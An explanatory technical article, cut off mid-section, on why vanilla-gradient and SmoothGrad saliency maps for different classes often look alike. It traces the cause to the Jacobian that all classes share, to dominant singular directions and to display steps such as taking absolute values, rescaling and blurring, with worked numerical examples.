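# Why vanilla gradients and SmoothGrad can give similar heatmaps for different classes

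## What a class saliency map is meant to show

A class saliency map is a heatmap whose bright pixels mark the parts of an image that mattered most to a classifier's score for one class, such as "tiger cat". People use these maps to check the predictions of neural networks, whose calculations are too long to read directly. Each map is specific to one network, one image and one class, so a user who switches the class would expect different pixels to be bright.

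Suppose a photograph shows a boxer dog and a tiger cat side by side, and a classifier gives both classes high scores. A user makes one map for "boxer" and one for "tiger cat" with the vanilla gradient, the simplest of the methods that work backwards from a score to the pixels. Both maps show bright dots scattered over both animals in nearly the same places, and the user could not tell which map was for which animal without the labels.

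*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows maps for a dog and a cat that look alike in this way. Those maps were made with guided backpropagation, a relative of the vanilla gradient that also discards negative values on the way back through the network, so they are only indirect evidence about the vanilla gradient. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested the vanilla gradient itself in *Salient deconvolutional networks*. They ran a picture of a house through AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and made maps for the unit with the strongest response, a second unit chosen at random, and a random mixture of all the units. The maps barely differed, particularly when they started from the deepest layers, where each unit stands for a class.

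This matters to anyone who uses a map to check a prediction. If the network answers "tiger cat" and the map highlights the cat's face, the user is inclined to accept the answer. But if the "boxer" map highlights the same pixels, the first map gave no reason to prefer one answer to the other. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, shows a picture of a Siberian husky with one map for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", and the two maps look essentially the same. These are attention maps, not gradients, but she extends the point to saliency maps generally because they tend to highlight edges. She also objects to the habit of showing only the map for the correct class. A model that is always wrong could produce identical maps for every class, and a reader who saw just one of them might still be reassured. A study with human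 subjects called HIVE, cited in *CASE* (Williamson, Ji and Dwyer, 2025), gives this worry some support. It found that visual explanations can increase people's trust even when the model is wrong.

### From pixels to class scores

A convolutional network receives an image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue, and passes it through a series of layers. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the grid. Each filter responds to one local pattern, and its responses at all positions form a grid called a feature map, which shows where the pattern occurs. Filters in early layers respond to simple patterns such as edges, while those in the last convolutional layers can respond to parts of objects. Many networks also have pooling layers between the convolutions, which shrink the feature maps, often by keeping only the largest value in each small neighbourhood.

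Most of these networks also apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit) after each convolution, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The ReLU makes the network non-linear. It also affects the maps, because it determines which paths through the network are active for a given image.

The final layer turns the features into one number per class, the logit. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. If S_c is the logit of class c, its probability is

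P_c = exp(S_c) / Σ_j exp(S_j),

where the sum runs over all classes. Only differences between logits count here. Adding 10 to every logit leaves every probability unchanged, while a lead of 1 for "tiger cat" over "boxer" makes the cat about 2.7 times as probable as the dog, whatever the two logits are.

The derivative of a logit with respect to a pixel value is the rate at which the logit changes when that value changes slightly. If the derivative is −2, raising the pixel value by 0.01 lowers the logit by about 0.02. The input gradient contains the signed derivatives of one logit with respect to every pixel value. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, has 150,528 of these derivatives.

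Backpropagation finds all of these derivatives in a single backward pass, so a program doesn't have to estimate them by changing one pixel value at a time. It starts at the logit and works back to the image layer by layer, using the chain rule to turn the derivatives at each layer's output into derivatives at its input. A ReLU passes the derivative back unchanged where its input in the forward pass was positive, and sets it to zero elsewhere. For example, if the inputs to three ReLUs were 3, −1 and 2, and the derivatives at their outputs are 0.4, 0.9 and −0.5, then the derivatives at their inputs are 0.4, 0 and −0.5.

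### The vanilla-gradient recipe

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) described the method in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They called it image-specific class saliency and noted that a similar technique already existed for Bayesian classifiers. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) later called the plain gradient "vanilla" in *SmoothGrad* to distinguish it from their own variant.

Simonyan and colleagues began with a classifier simple enough to read off. If the score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c, then the size of each weight gives the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not a weighted sum. Close to one particular image I₀, though, a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by one:

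S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, with w = ∂S_c/∂I evaluated at I₀.

The weights of this local approximation are the input gradient. The recipe that follows has four steps.

1. Run the image forward through the trained network and keep the intermediate values that the backward pass will need.
2. Choose a class and take its logit. In practice this means setting the derivative at the output to 1 for the chosen class and to 0 for all the others.
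3. Backpropagate from that logit to the pixels. Each pixel now has three signed derivatives, one per colour channel.
4. Take the absolute value of each derivative and keep the largest of the three. In symbols, the map's value at row i and column j is M(i, j) = max_k |w(i, j, k)|, where k runs over the colour channels.

A pixel with derivatives of 0.2 for red, −0.7 for green and 0.1 for blue therefore gets the value 0.7. The resulting magnitude map shows how strongly a small change at each pixel would move the logit, but not in which direction, which a signed map would also show. Only step 2 uses the choice of class directly, and the image and the trained weights are the same for every class.

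Simonyan and colleagues deliberately chose the logit over the softmax probability. In a related experiment, where they generated images to maximise a class score, they avoided the probability because it can rise just because the scores of other classes fall. A pixel might matter to the probability of "tiger cat" only because it lowers the score for "boxer". Descriptions of the method are not always consistent about which quantity to differentiate. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* refers to the gradient of the loss function in its prose and of the class score in its recipe, and it explains the sign of the result in terms of the class probability. These quantities do not in general give the same map, so a user comparing two maps should check which one the software differentiates.

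A large value in M marks a pixel that needs only a small change to move the score a lot. Simonyan and colleagues expected such pixels to lie on the object, which is reasonable but does not follow from the definition. A feature can matter a lot to the score and still have a small derivative if the score has already levelled off in response to it. Smilkov and colleagues call this saturation. They also describe raw gradient maps as visually noisy and only roughly matched to the regions a person would pick out. Simonyan and colleagues printed maps only for each image's highest-scoring class, so their figures do not show whether a second class would have produced a different map.

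Two later methods are often compared with this one. SmoothGrad averages the input gradients of many copies of the image, each with different random noise added to its pixels. Grad-CAM stops the backward pass at a hidden layer, usually the last convolutional one. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by its importance to the chosen class, combines them into a coarse heatmap, and enlarges the heatmap to the size of the image.

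### Weights, location and class

When someone says a saliency method works, they may mean that its maps depend on what the network has learned, that they highlight the object, or that they change with the class. These are separate properties, but people often treat evidence of one as evidence of another.

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known test of whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. The researchers replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working towards the input, and compared the new maps with the originals. Vanilla-gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but guided backpropagation maps did not, however much of the network was randomised. The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorised more than 95% of the training set. The vanilla-gradient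 and SmoothGrad maps from these networks differed substantially from those of networks trained on the true labels.

These are good results for the vanilla gradient, but they compare one network with another. As Williamson and colleagues point out, the test does not measure how maps vary between classes within the same network. A network's maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" can depend heavily on the trained weights and still be almost the same, because both come from the same weights.

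Location is easier to confuse with class, since a map that highlights a cat looks like a map for the class "cat". Mahendran and Vedaldi's results separate the two. In the same paper that found the choice of unit hardly mattered, they used vanilla-gradient maps to separate objects from their backgrounds in a benchmark of 4,276 images. They scored each outline by its overlap with the true outline, as a percentage of the total area the two covered. The maps averaged 57.1 with AlexNet, against 46.3 for a fixed blob that ignored the image. Only 215 of the benchmark's 445 object categories were among the classes in the network's training data. The maps seem to have found whatever foreground object the network had detected, without much help from the class label.

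A saliency map can also highlight the object when the prediction is wrong. *Saliency Maps* includes a photograph of an octopus that VGG-16, a widely used network, classified as "eel" with a probability of 70%. The SmoothGrad map for "eel" mostly highlighted the octopus. This rules out some explanations of the mistake, such as reliance on the sea floor alone, but it doesn't show what about the octopus made the network favour "eel" over other classes.

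Some tests of location also give evidence about whether a map depends on the class. *There and Back Again* (Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues, 2020) compares methods using the pointing game, in which a map scores a hit if its brightest point lands on an object of the named class or within 15 pixels of it. Hits are easy to score on the many photographs that have one large object near the middle, and always pointing at the centre of the image scored 69.6% on a standard set of test photographs. It scored 42.4% on a difficult subset, in which the named object covers less than a quarter of the image and at least one other class is present. If two objects stand well apart, a map that is the same for every class can hit at most one of them, so the difficult subset comes closer to testing whether the map depends on the class.

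A direct test keeps the network, the image and the method fixed and changes only the class. How much the map then changes is the method's class sensitivity, which is in doubt when the boxer and tiger-cat maps look alike. Class sensitivity is narrower than what Selvaraju and colleagues mean by "class-discriminative", which requires a map to localise the named category in the image. It also doesn't guarantee a good map by itself, because a method that drew a new random pattern for every class would be highly class-sensitive but uninformative.

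Published results on gradient maps are mixed. Smilkov and colleagues took images with two recognisable objects, made a map for each object's class, scaled both maps to between 0 and 1, and subtracted one from the other. Judging by eye, they thought SmoothGrad separated the objects better than the other methods they tried, and that guided backpropagation separated them least. They left open why the methods differ. Their pictures suggest that near-identical maps are not inevitable, although subtraction shows only what differs between two maps and gives little idea of how much they have in common.

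### When two classes should look alike

Similar maps for different classes can be correct. Williamson and colleagues suggest that maps for unrelated labels, such as "airplane" and "barbell", should differ more than maps for related ones, such as "terrier" and "poodle". A network may score both dog breeds partly on the muzzle, ears and coat, in which case faithful maps for both would highlight those parts.

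The same paper describes this in terms of features. A feature supports a class if increasing it would raise that class's score, and one feature can support several classes at once. A tiger shark and a great white shark share many marine features, and only a few subtler traits distinguish them. The gradient of one shark's logit responds to both the shared and the distinguishing features, because the logit measures that shark's score, not the difference between the two sharks' scores.

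A region can also matter to two classes in opposite ways. The cat's striped flank may raise the "tiger cat" logit and lower the "boxer" logit by a similar amount. Because the flank is relevant to both scores, both magnitude maps correctly show it, even though it is evidence for "tiger cat" and against "boxer".

How to interpret similar maps depends on the classes being compared. Similar maps for two terrier breeds may accurately show evidence that the classes share. That explanation is much less plausible for a husky and a flute, where the similarity more likely comes from the calculation that produced the maps.

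## Computing the gradient for two classes: what the backward pass shares

A classifier turns the image into one list of features at its last hidden layer and computes the logit for every class from that list. Backpropagating from "boxer" and then from "tiger cat" therefore repeats nearly the whole calculation, changing only the starting numbers.

### The shared Jacobian

Let h(x) be the list of features that the network computes from an image x. The logit of class k is a weighted sum of these features plus a constant:

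f_k(x) = w_k · h(x) + b_k.

The weight vector w_k has one entry per feature. Training fixes w_k and b_k, so they are the same for every image. Differentiating with respect to the pixels removes the constant, and the chain rule gives the input gradient as

∇f_k(x) = Jᵀ w_k, with J = ∂h/∂x.

J is the Jacobian of the last hidden layer. It has a row for every feature and a column for every pixel value, and each entry is the rate at which one feature changes with one pixel value. J depends on the image and the trained weights of the earlier layers, but not on the class k.

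For a network with 512 features and a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, J has about 77 million entries. Backpropagation computes the product Jᵀw_k without constructing J, so it is easy to overlook that both backward passes use the same J. Each row of J is the gradient of a single feature and can be viewed as a signed map. The input gradient of class k is a weighted sum of these 512 maps, with the entries of w_k as the weights.

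Two mixtures of the same ingredients can still be very different. A convenient measure of their likeness is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are exactly opposed. For classes i and j it is

cos(∇f_i, ∇f_j) = w_iᵀ(JJᵀ)w_j / √[ w_iᵀ(JJᵀ)w_i · w_jᵀ(JJᵀ)w_j ].

The matrix JJᵀ has one row and one column per feature. Its diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature responds to the pixels, and the other entries measure how similarly two features respond to the same pixels. If all features were equally sensitive and no two overlapped, JJᵀ would be a multiple of the identity matrix, and the gradients would be exactly as similar as the class weights. Otherwise, J can make the angle between the gradients differ from the angle between the class weights.

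Two classes that use different features can still have similar input gradients if those features depend on the same pixels. Suppose one class uses only a "muzzle" feature with gradient (1, 1, 0) over three pixels, and another uses only a "whiskers" feature with gradient (0, 1, 1). The classes share no features, so their weight vectors have a cosine similarity of 0. But both features depend on the middle pixel, so the classes' input gradients have a cosine similarity of 0.5.

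### A worked example with a dog and a cat

Differences in sensitivity can have a larger effect. For example, suppose a network has three features, for "dog", "cat" and "fur", and its input is an image of four one-channel pixels. The first three pixels each affect one feature, in that order, with slopes of 1, 1 and 3, and the fourth affects none. The class weights on the features are w_dog = (2, −1, 1) and w_cat = (−1, 2, 1), so the two classes have weights of opposite sign on the dog and cat features but the same weight on fur.

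| Pixel | Feature it drives | Slope | Gradient of the dog logit | Gradient of the cat logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| 2 | cat | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | fur | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The final-layer weight vectors for dog and cat have a dot product of −2 − 2 + 1 = −3, and each has a squared length of 6. Their cosine is therefore −0.5, so they point in partly opposite directions. The input gradients are (2, −1, 3, 0) and (−1, 2, 3, 0). Their dot product is −2 − 2 + 9 = 5 and each has a squared length of 14, so their cosine is about +0.36.

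The change comes entirely from the fur slope. JJᵀ has 1, 1 and 9 on its diagonal, so the agreement about fur counts nine times as much in the gradients as in the weights. With the same class weights and a general fur slope s, the cosine between the gradients is (s² − 4)/(s² + 5), which is −0.5 when s is 1, 0 when s is 2, and 0.91 when s is 10.

The shared component in the example is the average of the two gradients, (0.5, 0.5, 3, 0). Each class's gradient differs from it by only 1.5 on each of the first two pixels, in opposite directions for the two classes. With more classes, the natural choice for the shared component is Jᵀw̄, where w̄ is the average of all the class weight vectors. This component can be large without helping the network tell classes apart. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) points out that adding the same function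 to every logit can change the logit gradients arbitrarily without changing the loss.

### Down through the layers

The same sharing is visible one layer at a time. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, write the gradient of a ReLU network as a chain of matrices. With L hidden layers it reads

∇f_k = W₁ᵀM₁ W₂ᵀM₂ … W_LᵀM_L w_k.

The backward pass computes this product from right to left. W_l contains the weights of layer l, which can be a convolution, since that is also a kind of matrix multiplication. M_l is a diagonal matrix that applies the ReLU step. The forward pass has already set its diagonal entries, called gates, to one (open) or zero (closed). Only w_k, at the far right, depends on the class.

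Max-pooling also passes the derivative to the same positions for both classes. Suppose a pooling window contains the values 0.2, 1.5, 0.7 and 0. The forward pass keeps 1.5, so the backward pass sends the whole derivative to that position and zero to the other three. If the derivative arriving at the window is 0.6 for "boxer" and −0.3 for "tiger cat", the two classes get different values at the position of the 1.5 and zeros at the other three. *Switched linear projections for neural network interpretability* (2019) shows that once the forward pass has determined which neurons are active and which ones max-pooling selects, each neuron in a ReLU network computes a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant.

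This argument does not cover guided backpropagation or the deconvolutional network, an older visualisation method. Simonyan and colleagues noted that the deconvolutional network applies its ReLU test to the signal coming back, whereas the true gradient applies it to the layer's input from the forward pass. The returning signal depends on the class, so the deconvolutional network has no class-independent J. Guided backpropagation applies both tests, so it has no such J either. *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* (Nie, Zhang and Patel, 2018) attributes the similar maps from these methods to the ReLU on the returning signal, which makes the backward pass partly reconstruct the input image, whatever the class.

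In Nie and Patel's formula for the true gradient, the last step of the backward pass produces the input gradient by adding up copies of the first layer's filters. Each copy sits where its filter was active and is multiplied by a coefficient that comes back from the later layers. Maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" use the same filters at the same positions, and the class affects only the size and sign of the coefficients.

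The edge and texture filters in the early layers also make the maps more alike. The outline of an ear or a patch of striped fur opens gates for a particular set of filters, and many classes depend on those filters. A "flute" logit will usually have non-zero derivatives with respect to edge features on a husky's face, because the network also uses edges to recognise flutes. The fine detail of the "flute" map therefore follows the husky.

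Rebuffi and colleagues found evidence that early features are less class-specific than later ones. They measured how much each layer's average activations varied across images drawn evenly from the classes, and how accurately a linear classifier could predict the class from that layer's features. Both measures generally rose with depth in VGG-16 and ResNet-50. However, they measured features rather than gradients, and an edge feature shared by two classes can still raise one class's score while lowering the other's.

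### When one direction dominates

So far, the argument for the true gradient is algebra, except for the claims about what early filters detect. The algebra holds for any network of this form, trained or untrained. The similarity between the gradients of two real classes depends on the values in J and in the class weights, which can only be found by measurement.

The singular value decomposition is the standard way to describe what J does. It writes J as a sum of separate links between pixels and features:

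J = Σ_m σ_m u_m v_mᵀ.

Here v_m is a pattern of pixels, u_m is a pattern of features, and the singular value σ_m is the strength of the link between them. A small change to the image along v_m changes the features along u_m by σ_m times as much. The different v_m are at right angles to one another, as are the different u_m. Putting this into the formula for the input gradient gives

∇f_k = Σ_m σ_m (u_m · w_k) v_m.

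If σ₁ is much larger than all the other singular values, the first term is much larger than the rest for any class whose weights have a reasonable component along u₁. The input gradient for every such class is then almost the pixel pattern v₁ multiplied by a single number, which can be negative. In the dog-cat example, the dominant direction is fur, with a singular value of 3, while the others each have a singular value of 1. If the cat's weight on fur were −1 instead of 1, its gradient would be (−1, 2, −3, 0) and its cosine with the dog's gradient would be −0.93. This reversal would be visible in a signed map but not in a magnitude map.

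A large first singular value does not always make the gradients of two classes similar. Suppose J has 512 singular values, the first ten times as large as each of the others, and two unrelated classes have weights spread evenly over all the directions. The strong direction contributes 100 to the squared length of each gradient and the 511 weak ones together contribute 511, so the strong direction alone gives a cosine of only about 0.16 in magnitude. For class weights drawn at random, the typical magnitude of the cosine is roughly √(Σσ_m⁴)/Σσ_m², which approaches 1 only when the first direction outweighs all the others combined. The signed cosine averages zero over random draws, since a class's component along u₁ is equally likely to be negative or positive.

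Real class weights are not drawn at random, and any component that two classes share makes their gradients more similar. In the worked example, both animals have a positive weight on fur, so the sensitivity of that feature adds to both gradients in the same direction.

Some methods do reach the extreme case. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf studied methods that replace the gradient with modified backward rules. Several of these methods pass back only positive contributions, so their backward pass is a product of matrices with no negative entries. The researchers proved that, under mild conditions, such a product converges to a rank-one matrix, which has a single non-zero singular value, as the number of layers grows. Each multiplication narrows the cone of directions that the result can take. Using one of these rules, they made VGG-16 maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" and scaled both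 to between 0 and 1. The L1 norm of the difference, which is the sum of the absolute differences, was 0.000371.

The true gradient uses weight matrices that contain both positive and negative numbers, so the theorem does not apply to it. Sixt and colleagues state that the gradient does not converge to rank one. To test convergence, they replaced the class's starting vector with two random vectors, propagated both backward, and measured the cosine between the results at each layer. Most of the modified rules reached a cosine of at least 0.99. One method that did not is equivalent, in simple ReLU networks, to multiplying the gradient by the input.

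This is good evidence against a complete collapse in the networks they tested (VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network). It is weaker evidence about pairs of real classes, because the weights of two classes may have a part in common, unlike two random starting vectors.

### Dominant directions in trained networks

J could favour a few directions, a case between complete collapse and no preference at all. *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019) reports singular values for the same J, the Jacobian of the last feature layer, at a number of test images. It also compares the dominant singular vectors with adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an image designed to alter the prediction. In every trained network, the perturbations aligned strongly with the dominant singular vectors and less with lower-ranked ones. A random network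 did not show this alignment. The finding suggests that a few directions account for much of what can change a trained network's answer, although alignment alone does not show how much larger the first singular value is than the rest.

Depth is one possible cause. Earlier theory, including *The Emergence of Spectral Universality in Deep Networks* (2018), covers the singular values of a Jacobian written as a product of gates and weights, for networks with random weights. In *Why Deep Jacobian Spectra Separate* (2026), Haas, Gatine and colleagues treated the gates as fixed, which reduces the Jacobian to a product of masked matrices. They proved that at random initialisation the leading singular values grow or shrink exponentially with depth, each at a different rate. The ratio of each one to the next larger one therefore tends to zero as the number of layers goes to infinity.

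But the rates can be very close together. For a width of 128 with half the gates open, which Haas and colleagues used in their experiments, their formula puts the first two rates only about 0.008 apart per layer. At that difference, the largest singular value is only about 8% above the second after ten layers, far too little to dominate. Training seems to matter more. After they trained a ten-layer network of this kind on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the singular values had separated into two clusters, as they would if a limited group of directions had become dominant. The gates stayed fixed in this experiment, whereas in an ordinary convolutional network they change with every image. The result therefore supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in the networks people make saliency maps for.

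*Residual Alignment* (Li and Papyan, 2024) measured ordinary trained ResNets, though only one block at a time. In a ResNet, each block adds its output to its input through a skip connection. For each block, the paper computed the matrix of derivatives of the added part with respect to the block's input. The leading singular vectors of these matrices lined up across blocks at different depths. This alignment was absent at initialisation, appeared during training, and did not occur in networks without skip connections.

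Aligned blocks can strengthen a direction. In one 16-block network, counting from the block where alignment began, the i-th block had a largest singular value close to 1/i. If the alignment were perfect, n such blocks would multiply the leading direction by (1 + 1)(1 + 1/2)…(1 + 1/n) = n + 1, so eleven blocks would make it twelve times as strong. A direction outside the aligned group would pass through unchanged.

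But the aligned group contained more than one direction, and its size grew with the number of classes. In fully connected ResNets, each block's Jacobian had a rank no higher than the number of classes. A ten-class network could therefore confine its gradients to about ten directions and give each class a different combination of them. The maps for two classes would then be similar but not necessarily identical. The alignment may be weaker in a standard ImageNet classifier, because Li and Papyan used strong weight decay (a penalty on large weights), which they say strengthens the effect, and they trained no network on the full ImageNet set.

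Comparisons of actual class gradients have given conflicting results. Nie and colleagues used a trained VGG-16 to make vanilla-gradient maps of a tabby cat for the highest logit and several randomly chosen ones, and judged that the maps differed greatly. Mahendran and Vedaldi saw the opposite with AlexNet. Both groups judged by eye, and they used different networks and pictures.

In a similar comparison on 200 images, Sixt and colleagues measured how closely the map for the true class matched the map for a random logit. They used SSIM, a similarity score that is 1 for identical pictures. The methods that do not collapse, among which they include the gradient, scored between 0.4 and 0.8. Such maps are distinguishable but have a good deal in common, as we would expect from a shared J with several strong directions.

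Using VGG-16 and 1,000 ImageNet images, Rebuffi and colleagues summed the signed derivatives across channels at each position. They then correlated the map for the most likely class with the map for the least likely one. The correlation was negative, which they attribute to the network having learned opposite relationships for the two classes. The negative correlation is also consistent with a strong shared direction along which the two classes have weights of opposite sign.

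### Shattered gradients

The gradient also varies from one image to the next, and in deep networks it can change abruptly. *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017) plotted the gradient of small random ReLU networks as a single input value changed. With one hidden layer, the gradient changed gradually, like a random walk. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, so the gradient at one point gave almost no information about the gradient at a neighbouring point.

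They explain this by counting paths through the network. For a typical pair of inputs, half the neurons in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. A path is open for an input only if every neuron along it is active. The fraction of the first input's open paths that are also open for the second therefore halves with every layer, and the correlation between the two gradients falls as 1/2^L over L layers. After ten layers, it is about 0.001.

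Skip connections greatly slow this decay. In a residual network with batch normalisation, which rescales each layer's activations, the correlation falls only in proportion to 1/(β√L), where β scales down each block's contribution. For 100 layers, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. They also found slower decay in residual than in plain convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. At 50 layers, the gradients of different photographs still had visible structure in the residual network but no longer did in the plain one.

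All of these correlations are between two inputs. Two classes on the same image have the same active neurons and therefore the same open paths, so shattering does not separate their maps. It affects J, which the classes share. When a small change to the image flips some gates, J jumps to J + ΔJ, and the gradient of every class k jumps with it, by ΔJᵀw_k. Some of the grain in a vanilla-gradient map depends on which gates happen to be open for that exact image, and the maps for "boxer" and "tiger cat" are computed with the same gates open. The grain can still differ between the two maps, because w_k weights the jump differently for each class.

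It is uncertain how much of this persists after training, because the theory concerns networks at initialisation and Balduzzi and colleagues expected shattering to decrease during training.

### Residual networks and vision transformers

The same derivation applies to residual networks. A block that computes h + g(h) has the derivative matrix I + G, where I is the identity matrix and G contains the derivatives of g, so the backward pass is again a product of matrices that do not depend on the class. The identity part passes the incoming vector back unchanged. Class-specific information can therefore bypass the block's filters, although the gates inside the block do not depend on the class, just as in a plain network.

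ResNet-50 averages each feature map over a 7-by-7 grid after the last convolutional stage. Sixt and colleagues observe that, in the backward pass, this average gives every position on the grid the same vector, w_k divided by 49. At that point the gradient for "boxer" is the same at the dog, the cat and the wall behind them. All of the spatial pattern in the finished map comes from the gates and filters in earlier layers, which are the same for both classes. The class can still affect where the map is bright, because w_k has more effect at positions where the features it weights heavily are active.

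A vision transformer divides the image into patches and combines information between them through attention, using weights that it computes from the patches. Most of these networks also end in a linear layer, so f_k = w_k · h(x) + b_k still holds, and the input gradient is still Jᵀw_k with one J for all classes. Unlike the gates, attention weights vary smoothly with the image, so J has to include their derivatives, but the forward pass fixes both the weights and their derivatives before anyone chooses a class.

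There is much less evidence about dominant directions in transformers. Li and Papyan leave transformers for future work. Haas and colleagues extend one of their formulas to products of arbitrary matrices, which would include the Jacobian of a transformer, but they describe that version as hard to interpret and ran their experiments only on fixed-gate networks. In a vision transformer with a linear final layer, the two classes certainly share J. It is an open empirical question whether that J concentrates on few enough directions to make the two classes' maps look alike.

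## Turning gradients into heatmaps: the effect of dropping the sign

Backpropagation gives three signed derivatives for every pixel of a colour image, but a heatmap shows only one brightness value per pixel, so software has to convert the three into one. The usual conversion discards much of what distinguishes two classes. This makes their heatmaps more alike, on top of any similarity the gradients already have from their shared Jacobian.

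### From signed derivatives to brightness

Taking the absolute value has the clearest effect. In the four-pixel dog-cat example, the input gradients are (2, −1, 3, 0) and (−1, 2, 3, 0), with a cosine of 0.36. Their absolute values are (2, 1, 3, 0) and (1, 2, 3, 0), with a cosine of 0.93. Raising either of the first two pixel values raises one logit and lowers the other, but the absolute value removes this difference in sign.

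| Display | Dog map | Cat map | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed derivatives | (2, −1, 3, 0) | (−1, 2, 3, 0) | 0.36 |
| Signed, rescaled to 0–1 | (0.75, 0, 1, 0.25) | (0, 0.75, 1, 0.25) | 0.65 |
| Absolute values | (2, 1, 3, 0) | (1, 2, 3, 0) | 0.93 |
| Positive derivatives only | (2, 0, 3, 0) | (0, 2, 3, 0) | 0.69 |
| Negative derivatives only | (0, 1, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |

Taking absolute values can never lower the cosine, because it leaves no negative products in the sum. It also gives unrelated maps a high baseline. Two independent maps of Gaussian noise have a signed cosine of about 0, but their magnitude maps have a cosine of about 0.64 (2/π). A cosine of 0.6 between two magnitude maps is therefore no evidence that the classes have anything in common. Subtracting each map's average first, as a correlation does, removes this baseline. In the dog-cat example, the correlation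 rises from 0.1 for the signed maps to 0.8 for the magnitude maps, so most of the increase there is not due to the baseline.

The vanilla-gradient method of Simonyan and colleagues also keeps only the largest absolute value across the three colour channels. Suppose a pixel's derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.7, −0.2 and 0.1 for "boxer", and 0.1, −0.2 and −0.7 for "tiger cat". More red raises the boxer logit and more blue lowers the tiger cat logit, but both maps show 0.7. Llorente, Boal and Sánchez-Úbeda (2023), in *A matter of attitude*, concede that taking the maximum may seem arbitrary but note that almost every later paper does it. The choice also affects measurements. Rebuffi and colleagues found a negative correlation between two classes, which could reflect opposite responses only because they had added the channels with their signs.

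Programs then usually rescale each map separately so that its smallest value becomes 0 and its largest becomes 1. This removes information about the gradient's overall size. If every derivative of the "flute" logit were a tenth of the corresponding derivative for "husky", the two rescaled maps would be identical, even though the flute logit would be much less sensitive to the image.

On a signed map, rescaling also moves the zero point. Llorente and colleagues point out that pixels with a derivative of zero then appear at medium intensity, which makes them look important. The fourth pixel in the table affects neither logit but has a brightness of 0.25 in both rescaled maps. The added brightness alone raises the cosine from 0.36 to 0.65.

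A few pixels often have far larger derivatives than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues found that these outliers can leave a map almost entirely black, and that capping values at the 99th percentile prevents this. In an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the cap gives the brightest 500 or so pixels the same value. If the cap is 1, a pixel with a value of 8 for "boxer" and 2 for "tiger cat" is equally white in both maps. Without the cap, the two maps can still look alike because both are almost black. The cap makes moderate values visible, and whether this makes the maps look more or less similar depends on how much those values differ between the classes.

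Some methods multiply the gradient by the image. Smilkov and colleagues warn that an edge in the photograph can then produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. Maps of the same photograph for different classes would then share that edge.

### The common envelope

Blurring a magnitude map can make two classes look alike even if their signed gradients have nothing in common. To see why, let J_p be the column of the Jacobian for pixel value p, which lists how strongly each feature responds to that value. The derivative of the logit of class k is then

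g_k(p) = J_p · w_k.

Now suppose that the class weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance τ². This is an idealised calculation, since training does not choose weights in this way. For two different classes i and j, averaging over the random weights gives

E[g_i(p) g_j(p)] = 0 and E[g_k(p)²] = τ²‖J_p‖²,

where ‖J_p‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the column. The first equation means that the signed gradients of two classes are uncorrelated. The second gives the expected squared derivative at each pixel, and k does not appear on its right-hand side. Every class therefore tends to have large derivatives where ‖J_p‖ is large and small ones where it is small. The pattern of ‖J_p‖ across the image is a common envelope: it limits how large the derivatives typically are in each place, while the class determines their individual signs and sizes. For a colour pixel,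 the same result holds with the squared lengths of its three columns added together.

A numerical example shows how strongly averaging can bring out the envelope. Let the derivatives be independent Gaussian numbers with mean zero, and let their variance be 1 in half of the image and 9 in the other half, in the same places for both classes. The signed maps have a correlation of zero. The squared maps share the variation between the two halves, which has a variance of 16 (the variances 1 and 9 each lie 4 away from their mean of 5). Each squared map also has random variation of its own. The square of a Gaussian number with variance v has a variance of 2v², which averages 82 over the two halves. The correlation between the squared maps is therefore

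16 / (16 + 82) ≈ 0.16.

Averaging each squared map over blocks of n pixels with equal variance divides the random part by n and leaves the shared part unchanged:

correlation = 16 / (16 + 82/n).

Averaging over blocks of 5 by 5 pixels raises the correlation to 0.83. Using absolute values instead of squares gives similar results, with correlations of about 0.26 pixel by pixel and 0.90 after averaging. Each block is about 2% of the width of a typical input image, so slightly blurring the heatmap or printing it small could have a similar effect.

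Taking absolute values before blurring prevents positive and negative derivatives from cancelling and leaves the envelope as the main visible pattern. Blurring the signed map first would average these derivatives together, and the correlation between the two classes would stay at zero in this example.

Real maps depart from these assumptions in ways that can lower or raise the correlation. Neighbouring derivatives come from overlapping filters, so they are not independent, and a blur removes less of the random part. If 25 pixels contained only five independent values' worth of information, the correlation after averaging would be about 0.49 instead of 0.83. Any weights that two classes share would make even their signed gradients correlate. The correlation between magnitude maps also depends on how much the envelope, ‖J_p‖, varies across the image. If it were the same everywhere, the maps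 would be two unrelated fields of uniform noise with zero correlation, although a person might still find them hard to tell apart.

### Dropping signs inside the network

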